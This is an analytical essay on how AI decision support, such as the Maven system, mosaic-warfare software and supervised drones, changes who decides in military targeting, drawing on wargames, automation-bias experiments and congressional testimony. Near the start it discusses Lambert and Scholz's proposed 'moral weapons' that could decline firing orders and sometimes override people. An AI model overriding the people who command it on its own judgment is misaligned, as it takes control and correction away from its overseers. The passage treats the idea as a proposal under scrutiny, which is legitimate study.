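This gives the robot more freedom to refuse than a soldier usually has. It could drop the junction at any time before acceptance if another officer offered it a more useful job. It is also unclear what "damages" would mean for a robot that owns nothing. Its designers could lower its scores in future auctions, but that would mostly hurt whoever needed the robot next.

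Under this protocol, a revocation takes effect when the bidder sends it, not when it arrives. If robot C revokes its offer at 10:00:00, the captain accepts at 10:00:03 and the revocation arrives at 10:00:05, the captain wrongly believes for two seconds that a vehicle is on its way. An enemy who jams the radio could prolong that mistake to an hour.

### Weapons that decline orders

Lambert's 1999 proposal included what he called "moral weapons". Each weapon would carry a program that applies the rules of engagement to the facts of an attack, and could decline a request to fire if the program determined that firing would break those rules. The system could log any decision to override the weapon, so that someone could review it later.

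Lambert and Scholz give the example of a missile on its way to destroy a railway bridge. If the missile detects a passenger train on the bridge, or receives a report of one, they want it to delay the strike until the train has gone.

They are less clear about who has the last word. They say that machines should sometimes be able to override people, but in the train example they ask only that the weapon be able to question the order before complying. The logged override implies that a person can insist. They would settle the balance by experiment rather than on principle, and they borrow a distinction from James Reason, who studied human error, between "the human as hero" and "the human as hazard". They want machines to leave people alone when those people are likely to do something brilliant, and to help or overrule them when they are likely to make a serious mistake, as the U.S. Navy did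 when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They acknowledge that the heroes and the hazards are the same people. A machine would therefore have to know in advance whether someone was about to act brilliantly or make a serious mistake.

The log is probably the most useful part of this design for accountability, because an officer who overrides a refusal cannot later claim that nobody noticed the train. But the weapon can refuse only if it has the right facts. Where safe deployment depends on fail-safe limits, Lambert and Scholz would require a formal proof that the system stays within them. Such a proof could show that a missile never attacks anything it has classified as a passenger train, but not that it can tell a passenger train from a freight train in fog. Officers might also start overriding the weapon out of habit if it often refuses by mistake.

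### Human command, machine control

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) distinguishes more clearly between people and machines. It was written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, and paid for by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The Hudson Institute describes mosaic warfare as DARPA's own concept, so DARPA had an interest in the result.

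The concept would replace some large ships, aircraft and ground formations with many small units that each do one or two jobs. A commander could combine them differently for each operation, like the tiles of a mosaic, and the enemy would struggle to tell what it was facing. For their wargames, Clark and colleagues imagined shifting 10% of future procurement funds to such units, which they estimated would buy more than $100 billion worth. They gave the work of reassigning units to software, because a human staff could hardly keep up with so many.

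They contrast their approach with network-centric warfare, which they say improved decisions by centralising them. Cebrowski and Garstka had argued for decentralising decisions. But the description roughly fits Iraq in 2003, where headquarters could see much more than the front line could.

Their planning process has five steps:

1. The commander sets the tasks, estimates the enemy's strength and chooses which units the software may use.
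2. The software asks those units what they could contribute, and they reply with bids that depend on their position, equipment and condition.
3. The software simulates different combinations and proposes one or more plans, including the units, tactics and movements.
4. The commander and staff check the plans against the strategy and accept one or reject them all.
5. The staff send out the orders, although the software might eventually do this too.

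Clark and colleagues compare the process to a ride-sharing app such as Uber. Only the commander can issue a task. A badly placed unit submits a weak bid, and a unit that cannot finish its job reports back, but neither is a refusal on legal or moral grounds. The commander can reject any plan, change the tasks and ask for new plans. In the wargames, the designers barred commanders who rejected a plan from making their own, to keep them from falling back on familiar tactics. These commanders could still veto plans, but they lost the right to choose the means, which mission command gives to human subordinates.

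The software also helps decide who commands whom. An army today normally sets up its chain of command first and then builds a radio network to serve it. Clark and colleagues would instead have the software place units under whichever commander could still reach them. If jamming split a force into three, the software would divide it into cells, and a very junior officer with almost no staff might command one. This would keep the force working, but it would also make authority depend on radio conditions, so an investigator would have to establish who was in command at the moment of a strike.

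Their one firm limit is that they do not propose to build a system that chooses its own tasks, writes its own orders and approves its own plans, which would be a "general" artificial intelligence.

### What the mosaic wargames tested

Clark and colleagues tested the idea in three wargames set in about 2035. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third and hardest, they had to disable a network of missiles and sensors in Tanzania and Kenya.

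Two teams played the American side in each game. The "traditional" team had the forces the Pentagon planned to buy and worked much as a staff does today. The "mosaic" team had forces of roughly equal overall capability and chose from three plans offered by a simple stand-in for the control software.

In the third game, only the mosaic team achieved its objectives. It lost more units than the traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much. It also issued orders faster and more consistently, partly because players regarded the software's plans as "85 percent solutions" and only had to adjust the details.

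The mosaic forces also scored much higher for complexity, which was supposed to confuse the enemy. The score was the natural logarithm of the number of ways a force could combine a sensor, a command post and a weapon. For example, a force with three sensors, two command posts and four weapons has 24 combinations and scores about 3.2. A force with twice as many of each has 192 combinations and scores about 5.3. A force with many small units will therefore score well almost by definition. The games could not test whether it would confuse an enemy commander, because the enemy followed a script, which the referees could adjust. The lack of a live opponent is a serious omission after Millennium Challenge, in which one sank much of the fleet. Clark and colleagues recommend using a live enemy team in future games.

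They also acknowledge that the mosaic team may have planned more operations simply because it had more players, and that the games assumed engineers had solved the problems of supply, communications, control software and autonomous vehicles. The games show what might happen if the design worked, but provide little evidence that it would.

The most interesting result for command is that the players readily trusted the software, quickly accepting most of its plans, including some with unfamiliar tactics. Clark and colleagues count this in favour of their hypothesis that commanders can learn to trust such a system. But the stand-in had none of the modelling that a real system would need, and its data on the units were extremely simplified. Players tended to accept the details without much questioning, and often compared plans by a single score that did not measure a force's capability. Some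 asked how a proposed force would operate, which the software could not explain. I read this as a warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, at least as much as evidence of justified trust.

In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in how many operations the two teams could run at once without using the software itself. Its returning players did this by leaving more of the tactics to subordinate crews under mission command. As losses mounted, the team had to go back to planning tactics in detail, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time to plan a sixth. Some of the benefit of machine control may therefore come from delegation of any kind, but the players found it hard to keep delegating when the fight went badly.

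An article in War on the Rocks that draws on three series of wargames also describes the mosaic concept as promising, but says the technology for a large-scale experiment was still under development.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is in service. Project Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Palantir's platform now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. On screen, it marks potential targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines. A separate function, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender",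 then proposes a weapons platform and a munition for each target.

In the mosaic design, the commander sets the task and the software searches for the means to carry it out. Maven also helps choose the task by flagging possible targets before anyone has decided to attack them. Formally, it remains a decision-support system. Officers issue the orders and can reject its recommendations. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. This is the company's account of its own product, and it does not show how much checking comes before approval.

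Pentagon officials credit Maven with a large role in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. James Mazol, a senior research official, said Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports both officials' remarks.

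These numbers come from people with an interest in the programme's success, and "helped" could mean anything from suggesting a target to displaying a map. The user counts do not match well either. Tom's Hardware, citing a Pentagon memo from March, reported just over 20,000 active users, so officials may be counting in different ways. The total number of strikes does not show how many hit the right target, a question that became urgent after an American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

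The way people check targets may also have changed considerably. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the agency then in charge of Maven, said the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. This calculation is hypothetical because the two figures come from different settings, but it shows why the limits of human supervision matter even when a person approves every strike.

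Maven's blue outlines warn the person looking at the screen, whereas Lambert's moral weapon would decline the order and leave a record if someone insisted. In Maven's case, an argument over refusal has arisen with a supplier, which Lambert did not expect. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Maven has used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a long dispute over the model's safety guardrails. A supplier that limits what its model will do has some power to refuse a military task, although it is outside the chain of command and does not know what the task is for.

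The Pentagon plans to make Maven permanent. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. He also moved its oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to Stanley's office, and made the Army responsible for future contracts. Maven's uses now extend well beyond targeting to logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley says it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Replacing several systems with one saves work, but it may also leave officers without a second source to check its information against.

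The Coast Guard also intends to adopt Maven under its updated force plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

### The American plan for command

Maven is part of a much larger Pentagon effort called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons from every service, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. A Navy ship could then fire at a target that an Air Force drone has found. The Pentagon later added "Combined" to the front of the name to include allies. The plan covers many projects. Some, including Maven, are in use, while others are still experiments.

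The plan's basic idea goes back to Owens's "system of systems", but the software can now recommend which weapon should attack which target as well as carry messages. Someone has to decide which of those recommendations need a human decision, and at what level. Connecting the equipment does not settle this. A Navy captain who fires at a target reported by an Air Force drone and recommended by an Army-managed program still needs to know who had the right to choose it.

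In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. One of its main projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop software agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A software agent is a program that can carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Another project, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with AI. Both projects are development plans and do not themselves give any agent a decision right. GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models, is already in service.

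The strategy goes further than the mosaic design in one respect. Clark and colleagues wanted the commander to set the tasks before the software began its work, whereas an agent that helps to plan a campaign can influence which tasks the commander considers. In his March memo, Feinberg likewise wanted to make "AI-enabled decision-making" the cornerstone of the Pentagon's strategy. None of this requires a machine to approve anything. A commander who chooses among three campaigns drafted by an agent still makes the formal decision, but may never learn of other options the agent left out.

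Computing power limits how soon any of this can reach the front. Mazol told the conference that the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. He wanted Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme to build government-owned data centres and put containers of computers near the fighting. The proposal was still before Congress in September 2026.

CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* compares three ways of organising a headquarters staff around AI agents, which it calls networked, relational and adaptive, and judges the adaptive one the most effective and resilient. It argues that smaller staffs with agents can produce better options faster than today's large ones, which are also easy targets. People would still have to check the recommendations and take over if the network failed. Taking over may be hard for a smaller staff, because a headquarters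 that has cut most of its planners will have few people left who can plan without AI.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine is more sceptical, and describes the effect of language-based software on human thinking and decisions as unexplored. Part of its argument is a fictional scenario in which an AI in a command post helps to run a potential war. The scenario is not evidence that the danger is real, but armed forces do not yet have good evidence to rule it out.

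### NATO and Ukraine

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. This adds national differences to the question of who decides. An officer from one member state might approve a target that software built in a second country flagged in imagery from a third, and each country might have its own rules about what officers must check.

In 2022, American forces used Maven to supply target coordinates to Ukrainian forces. Ukraine has its own system, Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map. The map is fairly close to the shared picture that advocates of network-centric warfare wanted, and people still make most of the decisions.

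Soldiers also make the decisions for many of Ukraine's robots. In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard said that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and drones instead of infantry. Operators steered the machines from a distance and could issue a task, change it or call it off for as long as the radio link worked.

Russian jamming often breaks that link, which gives Ukrainian engineers a strong reason to hand a little more control to the drone. With some attack drones, the operator still picks the target on a screen, but the drone now steers itself over the last few hundred metres, even if the signal disappears. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target in the last seconds, the operator may be unable to stop the drone.

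## Who decides in a mixed team, and can people keep up with the machines?

A Ukrainian drone operator who picks a target and then loses the radio link has decided to attack but can no longer call the attack off. Every strike involves several such decisions, and the officer who approves it usually makes only one or two. The software, its developers and the staff who set it up often determine the rest.

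### One strike, six decisions

Suppose that a brigade is looking for rocket launchers hidden among ordinary lorries in a valley with several villages. It uses decision-support software like Maven. The example is invented and armed forces differ, but the work might divide up like this:

| Decision | Who mostly settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| What to collect | Staff officers, who send out the drones | Hours or days before the strike |
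| What counts as a match | The data team that labels the training images, and the designer who sets the threshold | Months or years before |
| Which candidates to rank first | The machine, using a formula its designers wrote | Seconds after the drones send their pictures |
| What harm to accept | The commander, with legal and policy advisers | Before the operation, and sometimes again for one strike |
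| Whether to approve | The commander, or an officer with delegated authority | Minutes or seconds before launch |
| Whether to abort | The operator while the link works, and otherwise a rule the designers wrote | After launch |

If the staff send every drone along the main road, the software can find launchers only there, and the commander may wrongly conclude that the side tracks are clear.

The threshold for a match matters just as much. Suppose the drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. At a loose setting, the software flags 95 launchers and 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 99 lorries, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. At a strict setting, it flags 80 launchers and 0.1% of the other vehicles, or about 10 lorries. Nearly nine in ten flags are right, but the software misses 20 launchers instead of five, and those launchers may fire on the villages the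 next morning. Either setting could be reasonable. The odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher depend heavily on the setting, but an officer cannot tell from the picture which setting was used.

The people who prepare the data also decide what the software looks for. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, warned a congressional hearing in September 2026 that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption.

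The software's ranking matters most when staff are short of time. If it flags 194 candidates and staff can examine only 40, the ranking determines which 154 nobody looks at. An article in War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", because the software has narrowed the commander's options before the commander sees any of them.

The commander has the most say over how much harm to accept. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told the same hearing that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits that people set. But a limit on harm does not settle whether a strike is wise. In British targeting doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The article describes a hypothetical enemy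 commander in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but he is in secret ceasefire talks, and killing him would almost certainly end them. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. Software could estimate the likely casualties, but someone would still have to decide whether killing him is worth losing the chance of a ceasefire.

### Does the final approval settle anything?

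An article in E-International Relations (2022) makes the general argument that a decision is the output of a process, not a single moment. If a force changes the process, it changes the decision, even if the same officer gives final approval.

The article's main example is the "decision point" in U.S. Army doctrine. While planning an operation, the staff try to predict when the commander will have to make an important choice. They list the options in a kind of spreadsheet, along with the events that should trigger each one. For a river crossing, the options might be to cross at the northern bridge or to wait for engineers, and the trigger might be a report that enemy tanks have left the far bank. Reports arrive quickly during a battle and the enemy tries to deceive, so it is hard to know when the moment has come. If software watched the reports, planners would have chosen the options, the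 software would choose the moment, and the commander would choose one item from the list.

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, calls this mixture "distributed agency". In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) defines human agency as the capacity to decide and act. She argues that when people work with AI, this capacity arises from the interaction between people and machines, so nobody can understand it by studying either side alone. She places ways of working along a spectrum, from those that leave most of the choice to people to those that leave most of it to machines.

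Bode criticises a common way of designing military teams, in which engineers list what people and machines each do better and divide the work accordingly. The trouble with this approach is that giving a machine part of a job changes the part that remains. For example, an analyst who used to search through footage now watches for a program's mistakes, and people are bad at staying alert while they watch a system that usually works. In her view, someone who only comes in at the end of such a process may provide little more than the appearance of control.

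I think this argument is right about influence but can easily be taken too far. An officer who refuses to approve a strike still stops it, whatever the data team did two years earlier. That power matters a great deal to the people near the target. But it is narrow, because the officer cannot choose a candidate the software left off the list, or correct a threshold without knowing that it exists. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) worry about such hidden settings, arguing that system designers can build political and ethical choices into software where commanders will not see them.

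The word "agency" may also mislead, because Bode does not claim that software has purposes of its own, and she stresses that people designed it and labelled its data. Without that word, her point is that many people and a program influence the result, and the person who gives final approval may have less influence than the organisation chart implies. She recommends that armed forces map where choices are made in each task. She thinks it may be less of a problem if machines dominate data processing than if they dominate the nomination of targets.

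The power to refuse is useful only if the officer has time to find a reason to refuse and is willing to act on it. Researchers have studied both conditions, mostly in simulations.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Engineers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one operator can handle. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to put it back on track.

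Each robot goes through a cycle of one interaction followed by one period of neglect. The operator is busy with that robot only during the interaction, so the number of robots that fit into a cycle is the length of the cycle divided by the interaction time:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60/15 + 1, or five, drones. This number is called the fan-out. The operator spends 15 seconds on the first drone and then 15 seconds on each of the other four. The round takes 75 seconds, and by its end the first drone has just used up its 60 seconds alone. With a sixth drone, the round takes 90 seconds and every drone spends 15 of them waiting for help.

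This sum assumes that the drones need help in turn, that the operator notices at once and works without a pause, and that switching between drones takes no time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four of our drones would keep the operator busy for 60 seconds in every 75, or 80% of the time. Three would take 60%, so staying within the 70% threshold limits the operator to three drones rather than five.

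In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tried to measure these times with simulated search robots. They first estimated neglect time by letting a robot run until it got stuck, but the results were much too optimistic because users saw trouble coming and stepped in early. Users also often gave robots short, easy tasks because they did not trust them with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, the period in which a robot makes progress after an order, and divided it by interaction time to get fan-out. Our drone has a fan-out of five if it keeps working while the operator handles it, and four if it has to stop.

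They also argued that interaction time should grow with the number of robots. The operator has to look over all of them, pick the one that most needs help, remember what it was doing, work out a solution and give the order. If having five drones raises the interaction time from 15 seconds to 20, the fan-out falls to four, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the formula. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They put the waiting time in the denominator:

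fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 15 seconds, our example gives 60/30 + 1, or three.

To measure real waits, researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking enemy air defences. Nine of the 12 were serving officers or officer cadets. Each person used one of four versions of the software and did two sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The most basic version showed the schedule as a table of text. The most automated one armed and fired the weapons by itself when the simulation's rules of engagement allowed it, unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

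Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software, with the smallest cut for the most automated version. Operators' failure to notice a problem accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

The version that recommended changes to the schedule did surprisingly badly. Its users became so absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods it predicted that they lost track of the drones. This is a warning that advice may not save attention, but only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The experiment measured delay and did not test whether operators could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

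Engineers have since found ways to raise fan-out. One is to send a single order to many robots, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes. Earlier work it cites found that an operator could command eight to 12 robots at once. If one 15-second order serves ten drones, each takes only 1.5 seconds of the operator's time, and the formula gives a fan-out of 41. The operator may well be able to move 41 drones across a valley, but could not judge 41 possible targets in the same time, because each target may be different.

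Fan-out is still in use. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, found that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and that taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. The researchers used such figures to choose test fleets of five, ten and 15 drones. "Acceptable performance" is fairly easy to define for inspecting a structure, but for a weapon someone has to decide whether a drone flying perfectly towards the wrong lorry needs attention. Fan-out counts that drone as a success until somebody notices the mistake.

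### How long does a reviewer have?

Decision-support systems give the reviewer a stream of recommendations to handle instead of a fleet of robots. If three reviewers each work an eight-hour shift and split 1,000 recommendations between them, they have 3 × 8 × 3,600 = 86,400 seconds in total, or about 86 seconds for each recommendation.

War on the Rocks reaches the same number by dividing a day by 1,000 strikes, the widely cited pace of the American campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's own average for that campaign, about 340 targets a day, gives a little over four minutes per target. Neither number measures how long anyone spent on a target, because several teams may have worked at once and officers may have checked some targets months before the war.

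The 86-second figure leaves out breaks and handovers, and a rule that two people must agree would halve it. It also gives every case the same time, as if all were equally hard. If 900 recommendations are simple and take 30 seconds each, the reviewers have almost ten minutes for each of the other 100. But somebody has to pick out those 100, and if the software does it, a hard case wrongly sorted as simple will get only 30 seconds of human attention.

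A force can also give reviewers more time by assigning more of them. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations takes a little over 83 hours of work, or 11 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, which is not many people for a large army. Commanders choose how many people to assign and how many recommendations to act on, so the machine's speed does not force anyone to approve a target in 86 seconds. Commanders may still choose speed because the enemy is about to move or fire.

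More time helps a reviewer only if they have other information to check the software's output against. In five minutes, an analyst could compare a building the software has flagged with recent imagery and a list of protected sites. If the analyst has only the picture the software labelled, they will mostly spend the five minutes looking at the same label.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

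Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission), as when an officer overlooks a clinic that the software has not marked. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

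Trusting a machine too much or too little can get people killed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) attributes the American shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 to aversion, or too little trust, because the crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants saw pictures of ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a second opinion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the opinion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished extensive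 testing or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after seeing the AI's recommendation. The share rose to 25% among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Confidence in the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

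However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing can sensibly take advice from a well-tested system. The main results therefore measure how much people relied on advice, but a smaller analysis looked at accuracy. Among people who had done poorly during practice, correct use of the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

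Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those where the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice alone, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

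This is encouraging evidence that future officers can resist bad advice better than other people their age, but weaker evidence that West Point's training is the reason. The cadets volunteered for a small bonus on their course grade, and they answered in 2025, after three more years of public exposure to AI. They also did better during practice, answering 77% correctly against 52%, although the researchers adjusted for this.

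Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. I would be careful with this result. The researchers write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, that should be about half of the trials with advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 such trials before selection and about 260 after it. The study reports 516. The count for the public is also about twice as high as it should be. The "rejections" seem to include many people who had the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept it. The figures for wrong advice do not have this problem, because a person who switched to a wrong answer must have started with a different one.

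The experiment may also make supervision look easier than it is in a headquarters. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the software's box around a vehicle from the start and has no earlier judgement to defend. A headquarters could copy the experiment by having reviewers classify a sample of targets before they see the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the designs that best reduced automation bias made users verify the output independently.

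Accurate software makes the problem harder in one respect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software may still be the better choice for an army, because fewer mistakes may get through overall. Suppose that one program gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and suspicious reviewers catch 90 of the mistakes. Another gets ten of 1,000 wrong and trusting reviewers catch only five. The second team is more biased, but it lets through five mistakes rather than ten. A force therefore needs to measure the errors of the whole team, not just those of the software.

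In other research, Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow studied American cadets' attitudes to AI in future war. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work suggests that some military groups trust AI in principle but are conservative about how armed forces should use and oversee it. Such attitudes may influence behaviour, but they do not show how fast or how accurately a cadet would work beside a machine.

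Neither aircraft experiment tested whether people could judge the lawfulness of an attack. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, but did not have to decide whether a hostile aircraft was a lawful target, how many civilians were underneath it or whether the attack was worth the harm. The time limits of seven and ten seconds added pressure, but neither study compared the speed of teams with and without AI. Both studies also tested only errors of commission.

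### The approval button

Lawmakers heard these doubts at the September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the U.S. House of Representatives. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn told them. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. In Ukraine, she said, AI had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that such speeds make it difficult to establish afterwards whether anyone really weighed the strike.

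The commission opened with a story about what a person can notice. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic in his face and told his soldiers not to shoot at the men, who were celebrating their brother's wedding.

Ellison's decision is a good example of judgement that would be hard to program. But Ellison was standing in the street, and an officer who approves a target from an overhead image can't see anyone's face. To learn what is lost when software speeds up that officer's work, we should compare how the same officer judges the same image with and without the software. We also can't learn much from one good decision about how often soldiers in Ellison's position make the wrong one.

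Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted lawmakers to consider not only how autonomous a system is, but also whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether investigators can audit its decisions. He explained that statistical systems can produce very different outputs after a small change in the input. A reviewer who has learned to spot one kind of mistake may therefore not recognise the next.

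Mysyshyn's remedy was better testing under realistic time pressure, with checks on whether operators can interrupt the system and whether investigators can trace its decisions. Her claim about the button is hard to dispute, since a record of 1,000 approvals would look the same whether officers had checked every target or none. But a high approval rate does not prove that nobody was paying attention, because attentive officers would also approve every target if the software had been right every time.

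Some people who share these worries think AI could help with the checking. Feldstein told the commission that AI can verify intelligence, detect changes in imagery, and help defenders decide which incoming drones and missiles to deal with first. A program that compares old and new pictures might notice that a wall now separates a building from a military compound. People could make the same comparison, but rarely for thousands of sites every week.

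War on the Rocks goes further and proposes a "live red team", a second AI that looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. It could remind a commander of a similar strike that went badly, or warn that an ally would object. The article argues that this could improve on unaided human review, and that commanders would welcome it because their careers, and possibly their freedom, depend on getting these decisions right.

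In principle, a second opinion makes better use of scarce time. A reviewer with 86 seconds cannot investigate everything, but might consider one specific objection, such as a report that the building has reopened as a clinic. According to the article, though, questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. People would also learn to ignore a red team that objected to every strike.

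It would also have to be independent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on similar AI and so overlooks the same things. If both programs use a database that lists the clinic as a barracks, the second will confirm the first one's mistake, and the reviewer will probably feel more confident. Separate data would help, as would a reviewer who can consult a source outside both systems.

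The red team is still a proposal, but armed forces could test it fairly easily. They could plant known mistakes in an exercise, such as a school that the database lists as a depot. They would give the same cases to reviewers working alone, reviewers with one program, and reviewers with a program and a red team, and count the mistakes each group caught, the valid targets it rejected and the time it took. Military lawyers could judge the harder cases separately, so that a quick and accurate identification did not automatically count as a lawful decision.

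Exercises with planted mistakes would not replace records from real operations, because reviewers who expect mistakes may look harder for them. Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to review its strikes, establish whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets, and check whether the systems' errors had contributed to civilian deaths. He asked the commission how far the Pentagon was collecting data and verifying the accuracy of "all these 1000s of strikes".

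## Whom does the law hold responsible for unlawful harm?

If the Pentagon reviewed its strikes as Feldstein asked, it would probably find some that had killed the wrong people. Lawyers would then have to work out who, if anyone, is legally responsible. Suppose a colonel orders a brigade to stop the enemy from moving rockets through a valley. Software nominates a white van as a rocket carrier, and a captain looks at the picture for a minute and approves a strike. An allied army has a robot aircraft overhead. Its operator, a lieutenant, passes it the target, and it destroys the van, killing the eight farm workers inside.

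The deaths do not prove that anyone broke the law. The law of war forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, including checking what they are about to hit. If the captain made those checks and had good reason to think the van carried rockets, the strike may have been a lawful mistake. If the captain skipped an obvious check, the strike was probably unlawful but may still not have been a crime. Rona (2026) draws this distinction in *The Iranian School Strike*, which discusses Minab, where an American strike killed more than 170 people, mostly children. The attackers did not know that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had stopped using the building years earlier.

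### Did anyone commit a war crime?

A prosecutor must prove both what the accused did and what they had in mind, which lawyers call the mental element. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they aim at it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that the ICC's judges have read those words to mean virtual certainty. The captain believed the van was a military target and so is not guilty.

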